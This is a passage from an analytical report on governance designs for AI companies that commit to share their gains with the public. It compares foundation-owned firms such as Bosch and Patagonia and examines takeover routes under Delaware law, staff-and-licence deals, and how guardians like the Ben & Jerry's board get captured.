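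In either case, an attorney general could sue the foundation's directors for failing in their duty to the public. But both attorneys general are elected, and neither used that power to stop the 2025 exchange. The foundation could also make another exchange. California's agreement lets the foundation's own board decide whether to give up OpenAI's Class N shares, and with them its control of the company.

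## Votes and profits in two separate bodies: Bosch and Patagonia

The OpenAI Foundation's directors had to bargain with a company that most of them also ran. An owner can avoid this problem by giving the votes to one body and the profits to another, with different people in charge of each. The German engineering company Bosch has worked roughly this way since the 1960s, and the American clothing company Patagonia adopted a similar structure in 2022. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, is closer to OpenAI because one foundation holds most of its votes and part of its equity.

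| Company | Who controls it | Votes | Controller's share of the equity | Who owns the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand, a partnership | 93% | Close to zero | A charity (94%), a family nonprofit (5%) and Bosch itself (1%) |
| Patagonia | Patagonia Purpose Trust | 100% | 2% | Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit (98%) |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 77% | About 28% | Outside investors |

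Bosch and Patagonia in effect combine the trust from design B with the fund from design A, without the private investors. *Beyond Ownership As Usual*, by Manelli, Pek and colleagues, adds that such companies have an *asset lock*, a rule that stops the people in control from selling that control or taking the profits for themselves.

### Who votes at Bosch

The charity, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, directly holds 91.993% of Bosch's capital in shares that carry no votes, according to its audited accounts, *Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht 31. Dezember 2025*. A smaller foundation that the charity administers holds about 2% more, which brings the total to the 94%.

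In December 2020, the Bosch family announced that it would transfer its stake to nonprofits. According to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020), the family kept only 0.001% of the capital, which carries about 7% of the votes. Almost none of Bosch's dividends now go to a private person. Some accounts still give the earlier split, with 92% of the capital held by the charity and 8% by the family.

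The partnership has ten partners. The sitting partners appear to choose their successors, although Bosch announces who joins and leaves without saying who voted. Partners cannot sell their voting shares or leave them to their heirs, according to stewards.gr. Bosch said that two 72-year-old partners, one of whom had served since 1996, would retire in 2019 under an age limit. A Bosch partner probably has less reason to please the other partners than an Anthropic trustee has to please the other trustees, because the trustees need reappointment every year.

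Most partners who have joined recently came from other companies or universities, which can cause conflicts of interest. Bosch said that Gerd Chrzanowski left in March 2026 because the retail group he runs increasingly overlaps with its own business. The managing partner, however, tends to come from inside Bosch. Stefan Asenkerschbaumer, who holds the role now, is a former Bosch finance chief and also chairs the company's supervisory board. Two earlier chairs of that board, Hermann Scholl and Franz Fehrenbach, were former Bosch chief executives.

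The partners' task is to safeguard Bosch's long-term existence and financial independence, not to maximise the charity's income. Their mandate would therefore favour a new factory over a larger dividend.

### What the charity receives

In a German private limited company, the voting shareholders normally decide how much profit to pay out. The partnership therefore controls the dividend, and the charity receives nearly all of it. The charity received €151.8 million in 2024 and €166.1 million in 2025, and its dividend for Bosch's 2025 financial year is €258.0 million. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Foundation, Facts & Figures* (2026) reports that the charity has spent more than €2.7 billion on charitable work since 1964.

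These sums are small for a company of this size. The 2025 dividend equalled about 23% of the parent company's profit for the previous year. It was about 3.3% of the value of the charity's Bosch shares in its accounts (€5.055 billion), but only about 0.55% of the charity's proportionate share of the parent company's own equity. Bosch spent €7.9 billion on research and development in 2025 (Bosch, 2026), nearly three times what the charity has spent in its whole history. Profits that Bosch reinvests should make the charity's shares more valuable, but the charity cannot easily turn that value into cash because Bosch is unlisted.

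The charity is also in a weak position to ask for more. According to its accounts, it relies on the Bosch dividend to sustain its funding. Its securities portfolio would cover less than two years of grants, and it keeps its cash in an account with Bosch instead of a bank. The chair of its trustees, Christoph Kübel, and another trustee, Rolf Bulander, used to sit on Bosch's management board.

Even so, the partners seem to pay attention to what the charity needs. The latest dividend is 55% higher than the previous one, although Bosch's operating profit in 2025 was only 2.0% of sales. The charity had planned for the increase in close consultation with Bosch's management, and it intends to spend €166.4 million on hospital buildings in 2026. The partners' goodwill has supported the charity for six decades. If Bosch's articles had instead required it to pay out half of the parent company's 2024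 profit, the charity would have received about €345 million, roughly twice what it got.

### Patagonia's trust and nonprofit

Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard and his family gave the company away in 2022, when it was worth about $3 billion. The Patagonia Purpose Trust received all the voting stock, which is 2% of the shares. The Holdfast Collective, which funds work on climate change and conservation, received all the non-voting stock, the other 98%.

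According to press reports at the time, about $100 million a year was expected to go to these causes. If Patagonia paid out that amount, Holdfast would receive $98 million and the trust $2 million, which the trust could spend only on Patagonia's purpose. Holdfast gets only what the company does not reinvest, so it relies on the trust to limit reinvestment, just as the Bosch charity relies on the partners.

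Patagonia's two bodies are legally separate, but the Chouinard family oversees Holdfast and helps guide the trust. This overlap probably makes payments to Holdfast easier as long as the family agrees about what Patagonia is for. The structure won't get a real test until people who never worked with the founder run the trust and want to keep the money in the company.

### How Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board

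Novo Nordisk's foundation holds about 77% of the votes with 28% of the equity because its special shares carry ten times as many votes as the shares investors can buy. In 2025 it used those votes to replace most of the board.

Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak as its rival Eli Lilly gained ground in weight-loss drugs. In October 2025 the company announced that its board and the foundation could not agree on how much the board should change. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills and keep some continuity, while the foundation wanted a much larger change. Helge Lund, the chair, and six other directors said they would leave. On 14 November, less than four weeks later, a shareholder meeting elected the foundation's candidates, including Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair. Sørensen also chaired the foundation and was a former chief executive of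 Novo Nordisk. The foundation had enough votes to elect its candidates even if every other shareholder had opposed them.

Unlike Novo Nordisk's foundation, the Bosch charity could not remove any member of its company's supervisory board, even if the partners halved the dividend. However, Novo Nordisk's foundation was protecting the value of its own shares, which other investors also wanted to see recover. Its decision is good evidence that a foundation with votes can act quickly, but little evidence of whether it would make investors give up money for the public.

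### Do foundation-owned companies do well?

Most of the research on foundation-owned companies comes from Denmark, where foundations control many of the largest firms. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the others. Later work has mostly found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, with slower growth and less risk.

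*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundations were unusually stable owners whose companies replaced managers less often and borrowed less. Danish foundation-owned companies also have higher survival rates. This may be partly because foundations rarely sell their companies, and a company often disappears from the records when another firm buys it. A *Corrigendum* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2019) disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, had helped fund the research project. Independent replication would be welcome, though the funding doesn't make the findings wrong.

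A more useful result for anyone designing such an arrangement is that foundation-owned Danish companies performed better when the foundation's structure kept its board further from the company's management. The finding comes from *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, by Hansmann and Thomsen, which compared 113 of these companies with one another over 2003 to 2008. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a more distant board sees the company's choices much as profit-seeking outside owners would.

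Slides from Copenhagen Business School's Center for Corporate Governance give a sense of the size of the difference, using 121 companies over five years.

| Foundation's share of the company's board | Return on assets | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| More than 25% | 5.8% | 8.2% |
| 25% or less | 10.0% | 18.9% |

This supports keeping the people who protect the public's interest off the company's board, but only up to a point. The slides also include the hypothesis that an extremely distant foundation would know too little to supervise the company well. Bosch doesn't fit the theory neatly, because the charity is very distant but has no control, and the partnership that does have control is close to management.

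Selection bias limits what this evidence proves. Founders don't usually leave failing businesses to foundations, so foundation-owned companies tend to start out successful. Researchers who then choose companies by size leave out many that later did badly. Comparing foundations only with each other avoids the first problem, but foundations also choose how much distance to keep from their companies, and poor results can lead them to step in. Novo Nordisk's share price fell before its foundation's chair also became chair of the company's board. A researcher who looked only at 2026 would see a troubled company with a closely involved foundation, and might wrongly conclude that the foundation's involvement caused the trouble.

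The studies also measure company performance, but a profitable company can still pay the public very little. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* reports that foundation-owned firms in 28 countries score 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. But these ratings mainly cover a company's policies and conduct, so a company can score highly while paying a tiny dividend.

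### Companies with no investors to disappoint

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, doubt that we can learn much about AI companies from these precedents. Bosch and Patagonia have no investors who bought shares to make money, so their guardians never have to override such investors. Novo Nordisk does have such investors, but its foundation's mission largely agrees with their interests. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's) that have combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with those investors' interests from the start.

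The objection is right that sixty peaceful years at Bosch don't show that its partners could resist shareholders who were about to lose $100 billion, because Bosch has no such shareholders.

However, it applies much more strongly to some missions than to others. Guardians who delay a dangerous model cost investors money each time. Giving a charity ordinary shares costs the other owners money only once, and the charity then gains when they gain. After that, the guardians mostly have to stop the company's controllers from draining value away, which outside investors also want. A promise to pay the public later lacks this advantage, because the conflict with investors returns whenever a payment falls due.

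### Could an AI company use this design?

*Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) warns that a foundation-owned company may run short of capital if it cannot sell shares to the public. Bosch spent about €12 billion on research, development and capital investment in 2025, according to its *Strategy 2030* (2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 funding round, enough to cover spending at Bosch's rate for most of a decade. Bosch can largely fund its investment from retained profits, but no AI developer could pay for computing power at OpenAI's scale that way.

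An AI company could keep the two bodies and sell non-voting shares to investors. Suppose a trust holds all the votes and a charity holds 94% of a company worth $100 billion. In each funding round, the company sells new non-voting shares that make up 20% of the company after the sale, and the charity buys none.

| Funding rounds | Trust's votes | Charity's share of the equity | Company value at which the charity's stake is still worth $94 billion |
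|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | $100 billion |
| 5 | 100% | 31% | $305 billion |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | $931 billion |

The trust never loses control, however much the company raises. After ten rounds the charity still has 10%, about twice the fraction in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. But by then investors would own about 90% of a company whose directors they could not choose, so they would probably demand something in return, such as a kill switch or a veto over deals with affiliates.

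Investors in an AI company might also benefit the charity, because they would eventually want cash and the charity would receive the same amount per share as they did. At Bosch, no private shareholder is pressing for a larger dividend.

*Steward Ownership* (Sanders and Neitzel, 2025) points out that American tax law makes the design harder to copy because it creates major obstacles for foundations that own businesses. The Chouinards avoided some of these obstacles by giving their shares to a kind of nonprofit that isn't subject to the limits on private foundations, and they got no tax deduction for the gift.

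Anthropic's trust and fund are already rough versions of the two bodies. But matching the charity's 31% after five rounds would mean raising the public's stake from 4.7%, which would cost the other shareholders nearly $400 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders of a new AI company could set aside the same percentage before the first funding round, when they own nearly all the shares and the company is worth very little.

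## What happens when someone tries to take over the company

Nobody can buy control of Bosch, because its partners cannot sell their votes. AI developers, by contrast, have outside investors who would sell at the right price. A developer that has made a sharing commitment may therefore face a bidder who never agreed to it and would be richer without it.

### Seven routes to control

A bidder has at least seven ways to gain control of a Delaware company. The table shows how each applies to design A, whose public fund has no votes, and design B, whose trust has no equity.

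| Route | Whose consent it needs | Can the fund in design A block it? | Can the trust in design B block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender offer | The shareholders who sell, though the board can obstruct them | No | Partly, because its directors can obstruct the offer and keep their seats |
| Proxy fight (asking shareholders to elect rival directors) | The holders of most of the votes | No | Yes, for four of the seven seats |
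| Merger | The board and a majority of all votes | No | Yes |
| Sale of substantially all assets | The board and a majority of all votes | No | Yes |
| Charter amendment | The board, a majority of all votes and sometimes a separate class | Only if it harms the special rights of the fund's class | Yes |
| New shares | The board, up to the number the charter authorises | No | Yes |
| Move to another state | The board and a majority of all votes | No | Yes |

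The trust can block the last five because each needs a board resolution, which its four directors can refuse.

A board's main defense against a tender offer is a *poison pill*. This plan lets every shareholder except the bidder buy new shares at a discount once the bidder's stake passes a threshold, often 10% to 20%. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a bidder buys 15 of them. If the other shareholders buy one new share at $5 for each share they own, there will be 185 shares worth about $7.70 each, and the bidder's $150 stake will fall to about $116. In design A, the board would need to extend the same right to the fund's non-voting shares, or the pill would dilute the fund too.

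Directors can adopt a poison pill without a shareholder vote, and Delaware judges have let them keep one even against a generous cash offer. In 2011, a judge allowed the gas supplier Airgas to keep its pill against Air Products' bid of $70 a share. In 2015, Airgas agreed to sell itself to another buyer for $143 a share.

A bidder can get around a poison pill by winning a proxy fight, since new directors can cancel it. In design A, a bidder with enough support from investors could replace all seven directors. In design B, the bidder could replace only three, and the trust's four directors could keep the pill in place.

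If the buyer in a merger pays cash, non-voting shareholders can refuse the price and ask a Delaware judge to set the fair value of their shares. This right is called *appraisal*. The judge leaves out any value that the merger itself creates, so appraisal protects a public fund against a very low price but may not give it part of the buyer's premium.

An asset sale needs a stockholder vote only if it covers "substantially all" of the company's assets, and Delaware judges read that phrase narrowly. In 2004, a judge there let the newspaper company Hollinger International sell the Telegraph group, roughly half of its business, without a vote. An AI company could probably sell one family of models with only the board's approval.

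Charter amendments have more safeguards. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors must declare an amendment advisable, and then a majority of all outstanding votes must approve it. Section 242(b)(2) adds a class vote that protects even non-voting shares. If a class contains several series and the amendment would harm only one of them, that series votes alone. A public fund that shares a class with large investors could therefore hold a separate series to get its own vote on changes aimed at it.

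Section 242 also protects supermajority rules. If a charter requires an 80% vote to end the sharing commitment, only an 80% vote can remove that requirement, so a founder with 60% of the votes cannot lower the threshold first and then end the commitment.

New shares are much easier to use against a public fund. The board can issue them up to the number the charter authorises, and a listed company can raise that number for a listed class if more votes are cast for than against. In design A, the directors could sell a large block to a friendly investor, which would also reduce the fund's percentage. However, new shares don't always shift control. Anthropic's founders and trust kept their majorities through November share sales that Zinner puts at nearly $120 billion in total.

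A company that moves to another state gets a new charter, which can leave out a protection in the old one. In 2024, the advertising technology company The Trade Desk proposed to move from Delaware to Nevada. Its charter required two-thirds of the votes for an amendment, and its chief executive controlled about 49%. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti ruled that a simple majority was enough for the move, because the two-thirds rule covered amendments and did not mention conversions.

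### How a merger can avoid a class vote

Class votes have a similar gap. If a charter guarantees a public fund the same price per share as everyone else, an amendment deleting that guarantee would need the fund's approval under section 242(b)(2). But the company could create a subsidiary whose charter lacks the guarantee and merge into it, so that every share becomes a share of the subsidiary. Delaware does not normally require a class vote on a merger, so the investors' votes would be enough.

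In *Warner Communications v. Chris-Craft* (1989), Chancellor William Allen held that Warner's preferred shareholders had no class vote on its merger with Time, because any harm to them came from the merger and not from a charter amendment. A Chris-Craft subsidiary owned Warner preferred shares that would become new Time preferred shares in the deal. Warner's charter gave the preferred shareholders a class vote on harmful amendments, in words close to those of section 242(b)(2).

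In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), the preferred shareholders won because of a few extra words in the company's charter. Avatex planned to merge into Xetava, a subsidiary it had created for the purpose. The preferred shares would become ordinary Xetava shares and lose their special rights. But Avatex's charter required a two-thirds class vote for harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The Delaware Supreme Court held that this phrase gave the preferred shareholders a vote.

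Venture investors now routinely ask for similar wording. The notes to NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a template for start-up charters, also describe a *no impairment clause*, a general ban on acting in ways that circumvent the charter's specific provisions. Such a clause could help protect a public fund against tactics that nobody foresaw, but it is weaker than naming mergers and conversions directly, because Delaware judges tend to read special share rights strictly.

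A general promise in the charter to share gains with humanity is not a special right of any class of shares. Under the Fox and Snap ruling by Chief Justice Seitz (2024), the public's fund would therefore probably get no class vote on removing the promise, and better wording about mergers would not change that. A right to a fixed payment, attached to the fund's own shares, would be much safer.

OpenAI largely avoids the merger gap. The foundation must approve any sale of the company or its material assets, so a buyer would gain little by choosing one legal form of sale over another.

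Anthropic relies more on directors. According to loops, its pre-listing charter let stockholders convert Class T only with the trust's consent. After *Warner*, that rule may not cover a merger that cancels the share. Class T has no general vote, so unless the charter gives the trust a separate vote on mergers, the trustees can stop a merger only through the four directors they elect.

The trust may have to act quickly. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter gave it five calendar days' notice before a transfer of shares with at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman obtained that version in 2024 and analysed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*.

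The 2024 charter also contained one version of the threshold for overriding the trust, which required 85% of the votes of all shares "entitled to vote generally", excluding Class T. If the same wording applied today, Class F would presumably count, so no bidder could reach 85% without the founders.

### Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's nonprofit

In February 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company. The nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and described the bid as an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

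Musk could not bypass the directors, because the nonprofit had no shareholders who could sell him shares or vote for new directors. Only the board could accept his offer, and even then the attorneys general of California and Delaware might have objected.

OpenAI was already planning to end the nonprofit's control, so the board was not simply defending that control. Musk's lawyers said he would withdraw his offer if the board gave up the plan and kept the charity's assets off the market. Press estimates had put the nonprofit's future stake at about $30 billion, less than a third of what Musk offered. Whatever his motives, his offer made such a low figure harder to defend.

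OpenAI reportedly considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights as a defence against a takeover. Under the plan at the time, the nonprofit would have owned a minority of a company with ordinary shareholders, who might have sold to Musk or voted with him. Special voting rights would have let the nonprofit overrule even large investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank. The foundation's present power to choose every director gives it roughly the same protection.

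Refusing the $97.4 billion offer looks right on price so far, since the nonprofit kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion eight months later. Accepting would have given the nonprofit cash it could start donating immediately. Spending 5% a year would have come to nearly $4.9 billion, more than a hundred times what the foundation gave in 2025. But a competitor would have controlled OpenAI, probably with no obligation to share its later gains.

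### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

A buyer may not need a company's shares if it can get the people and the models. In a *staff-and-licence deal*, it hires the founders and leading researchers and pays the company for a licence, usually non-exclusive, to its models. The board can generally approve the licence without a stockholder vote, because the company has sold neither itself nor substantially all of its assets. Directors cannot easily stop the staff from leaving, because California does not enforce most non-compete agreements.

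Several AI companies have made such deals. Most of the figures below come from press reports.

| Deal | Payment | What shareholders received |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Investors got back about 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Investors sold out at about 2.5 times the price in the 2023 funding round |
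| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Investors got about half, and the rest went to roughly 40 people whom Google hired |

Investors made money in all three, so a public fund with the same shares probably would have too. But the Windsurf deal shows how a buyer can move part of the price from shareholders to staff. A fund with 10% of Windsurf's equity would have received at most about $120 million of the $2.4 billion, or 5%. Within days, another company, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf.

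A promise to share future profits would have done much worse than a fund, because any profits from the departing team's later work would belong to Google. The golden share drafted earlier for the $1 trillion company would not have helped either, since its veto covers only exclusive licences. The veto would need to cover any licence of the company's best models to a firm that is also hiring its researchers.

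Staff can also put pressure on a board by threatening to leave. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026), and the board reversed its decision. Microsoft did not have to buy any more shares, and a trust that chose every director would have faced the same threat.

Anthropic has a partial defence. Rijo reports that Anthropic's employees lose their voting Class E shares if they join a competitor. A rival that hires them therefore cannot use their votes against the trust, though it still gets their skills.

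### Pressure from lenders and suppliers

Lenders gain power when a company runs short of money. Since 2023, Delaware has let a secured lender take its collateral without a stockholder vote. The trust's directors in design B could refuse a dangerous loan at the start, but they could do little to keep the assets after a default. The fund in design A would be paid only after the lender.

Suppliers who lend can gain similar power. According to Rijo, Broadcom has committed to buy $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, and Anthropic can use the money only to pay rent on Broadcom's chips. The interest is added to the debt. After five years of quarterly compounding, Anthropic would owe about $15.6 billion on $10 billion of these notes at the normal 9% rate, or about $19 billion at the 13% breach-period rate. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets.

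For now, Anthropic has enough cash to resist much of this pressure. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October 2026, and Zinner puts net proceeds from the November share sales at about $117 billion. Together these are about three and a half times the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. The sales also removed some conditions, because Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of shares in place of financing that Anthropic could have drawn only by meeting agreed terms.

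But cash doesn't help if a supplier withholds chips that Anthropic cannot get elsewhere. Neither a fund nor a trust could force the supplier to deliver. A board might agree to delay a payment to the public to keep the company running.

A government could also seize the company outright, which no arrangement of its shares would prevent.

### Three deals tested on designs A and B

The following deals are invented. Suppose a buyer is willing to pay $1.2 trillion for the whole $1 trillion company, or to take only its staff and a licence. The table shows what the public has left after each deal, having started with $100 billion.

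| Deal | Design A: fund with 10% and no votes | Design B: trust that elects four of seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid | $100 billion to $120 billion if the bidder buys everyone out; $60 billion if it buys a bare majority and drains 40% | The promise, still unpaid; nothing if a kill switch lets the bidder disband the trust |
| Friendly merger | About $102 billion to $120 billion | $120 billion if the trust's directors insist; possibly nothing if they don't |
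| Staff-and-licence deal | $50 billion | $30 billion to $70 billion if the directors keep the promise |

In design A, a hostile bidder could buy the investors' 90% for $1,080 billion, replace the board and then cash out the fund in a merger. The fund would get $120 billion if the charter guaranteed it the same price per share. Without that guarantee, the fund could ask a court to appraise its shares, and a judge who excluded the value created by the takeover might award only $100 billion.

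The fund does worse if the bidder stops at just over half the votes. That takes only about 45% of the equity and costs about $540 billion, and it gives the bidder more reason to drain value from the company.

In design B, the same bidder could buy all the equity and still choose only three directors. Few would pay $1,200 billion for that. But a takeover becomes more attractive if the holders of 85% of the shares can disband the trust. The shares are worth $900 billion as long as investors expect the trust to keep the promise. A bidder who cancelled the promise would raise their value to $1,000 billion without improving the company. If the bidder offered $950 billion, the investors and the bidder would each gain $50 billion, and the public would lose $100 billion. Small shareholders might hold out for $1,000 billion, but a few large investors who knew that the bid depended on them would probably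 sell.

In a friendly merger, the fund in design A again gets $120 billion if it has an equal-price guarantee. Without the guarantee, the fund would get about $102 billion if the voting shareholders received about 20% more per share, as Delphi's founder did. The guarantee should apply to mergers as well as amendments, because otherwise the investors could remove it as part of the merger.

In design B, the trust's directors could refuse to sign unless the buyer sets aside $120 billion at closing. They might instead accept a promise to pay later, much as the Reuters trustees accepted a buyer who pledged to respect their principles. The buyer could then disband the trust's board. The public would have only whatever contract the directors had negotiated, and perhaps nobody could enforce it.

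Suppose the buyer in the staff-and-licence deal spends $400 billion, half on the licence and half on pay for the people it hires. The business left behind is worth $300 billion, so with the licence fee the company is worth $500 billion and the fund's 10% is worth $50 billion. In design B, a promise of 10% is also worth $50 billion if the directors keep it.

The trust's directors could try to get more by refusing the licence. If the buyer needs the models badly enough to pay the whole $400 billion to the company, the company is worth $700 billion and the public's share is worth $70 billion. If the staff leave anyway and the buyer does without the licence, the company is worth $300 billion and the public's share is worth $30 billion. Investors in design A own 90% of the company, so they would have the same reason to bargain hard, unless the founders whom the buyer is hiring control the investors'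 votes.

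## How guardians are captured and how they overreach

In all three deals, what the public got in design B depended on four directors who were willing to insist on the promise. Someone who wants to end the promise may find it cheaper to influence those directors, or the trustees who choose them, than to buy the company. Guardians can also use their powers so recklessly that they damage both the company and their own cause.

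### Four ways to influence a guardian

The most direct way to capture a guardian is to control who gets the job. Start-up boards often include an independent director who breaks ties, but Weiss points out that this person stays only as long as the founders and investors approve. Guardians who choose their own successors don't depend on that approval, but somebody has to choose the first group, and at Anthropic the company did.

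Guardians also depend on other people for information. Weiss separates *conflict costs*, which arise when decision-makers want the wrong thing, from *competence costs*, which arise when they want the right thing but misjudge how to get it. Removing a guardian's financial stake reduces only conflict costs. Founders who have worked on a technology for years will nearly always understand it better than an outside director. A guardian has to decide whether to trust them, and may approve something harmful or block something harmless as a result.

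Guardians of a sharing commitment mainly need financial information, such as whether the company really has to delay a payment or is overpaying an affiliate. The company's finance staff know this, but the guardians usually don't. The guardians could narrow the gap by hiring their own accountant, which is easier than finding an outsider who understands an unreleased model.

Money can influence guardians even if they own no shares. Sam Altman had no equity in OpenAI while he sat on its nonprofit's board. Yet Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which he held interests, including the fusion start-up Helion and the online forum Reddit. Such deals can affect a director's judgment even when the terms are fair. A company can also put pressure on guardians by withholding their pay, as the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's accused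 Unilever of doing in 2022.

The hardest influence to block comes from people who can make the company fail. In Weiss's example, a guardian cares only about society's interests. The company can add a safety feature that makes its product worth 10 more to society but slightly less profitable. Its only investor threatens to close the company by cutting off funding unless it releases the product immediately without the feature.

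| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the guardian does under the threat | What the threat costs society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Releases nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Releases the product without the feature | 10 |

In the last row, a perfectly honest guardian gives in, because an imperfect product is better for society than no product.

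The guardians who believe most strongly in a company's products are the easiest to pressure into cancelling a payment promised to the public, because they think the public would lose the most without those products. Suppose the products are worth $300 billion to the public, and the company has also promised the public $100 billion. If its only chip supplier threatens to stop deliveries unless the board cancels the promise, an honest guardian will cancel it to save the $300 billion.

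The supplier's threat has to be believable, though. A supplier that had lent Anthropic $42 billion, the amount Broadcom has committed, would lose heavily if Anthropic failed. But suppliers can profit in ways that don't depend on their shares. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims, such as early access to technology. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer may prefer that the developer spend its cash on computing power rather than give it away.

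### Amoral drift and employees with shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term *amoral drift* for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments over time. In their account, shareholders may care about a commitment but still sell to a bidder who will end it, because no single shareholder feels responsible for the result. Suppose a shareholder would gain $5,000 by selling and would give up $20,000 to save the commitment. If their shares have a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell costs them $5,000 but is worth only $20 to them. Directors who foresee such a bid may drop the commitment first to keep their jobs.

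Founders can guard against this by taking power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that this approach leaves out *superstakeholders*, who may matter more than shareholders. These are employees, suppliers and others who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot easily replace.

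Suppose an employee in design B holds shares worth $4.5 million while investors expect the trust to keep the promise. Cancelling the promise would raise the shares' value to $5 million, a gain of $500,000. Several thousand such employees could put far more pressure on a board than small shareholders could, because they can threaten to leave together.

The argument's premise that such employees push only for profit is probably too strong, since many at Anthropic have pledged shares to charity. But people who give away their own shares may still object when a board reduces the value of everyone's.

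### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2026

Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, sold itself to the consumer goods company Unilever in 2000, after its share price fell by nearly half. Unilever became the only shareholder but accepted an unusual board, which Fried and Reiter describe. Nine of the eleven directors chose one another, and nobody could remove any of the nine unless a majority of the nine asked for it. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom all the staff ultimately reported.

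For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. The directors later said that in 2008 they had stopped the chief executive from closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, a closure they thought would devastate the local economy.

They fell out publicly over Israel, where Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the 1980s. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence at the end of 2022, because it did not want its ice cream sold in Israeli-occupied territory. The chief executive added that the company would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had not approved that statement, and they told NBC News so. Israeli law made it hard to sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements.

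At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's shares. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand, which let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely without a licence.

The directors then sued Unilever for selling the Israeli business without their consent. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights groups. The board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose the groups, and Unilever could not unreasonably refuse them. Unilever later promised another $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choices of human rights groups, and an arbitrator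 found the refusal reasonable.

The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of President Trump and ousting a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

In December 2025, Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum. Magnum changed the bylaws of Ben & Jerry's to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

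The merger agreement gave the independent directors little help in court. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the agreement did not let the directors or the company's charitable foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

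Days later, Ben & Jerry's chose three new directors for the independent board. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the company added them improperly, while a spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen had already said in June that Magnum was destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*).

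Mittal has sued Unilever and Magnum for defamation, saying they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. In September, Magnum accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct as chair (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)).

Whatever the merits of the boycott, the owner was able to replace the people meant to restrain it. The owner controlled the chief executive, the money and, at least for now, the bylaws. Guardians of a sharing commitment would need a clear right to sue in the company's name and a rule against changing their terms of office without their consent.

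### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's guardians had much more formal power than the directors of Ben & Jerry's. The nonprofit's board fully controlled the company, and no investor could remove a director. OpenAI had told investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

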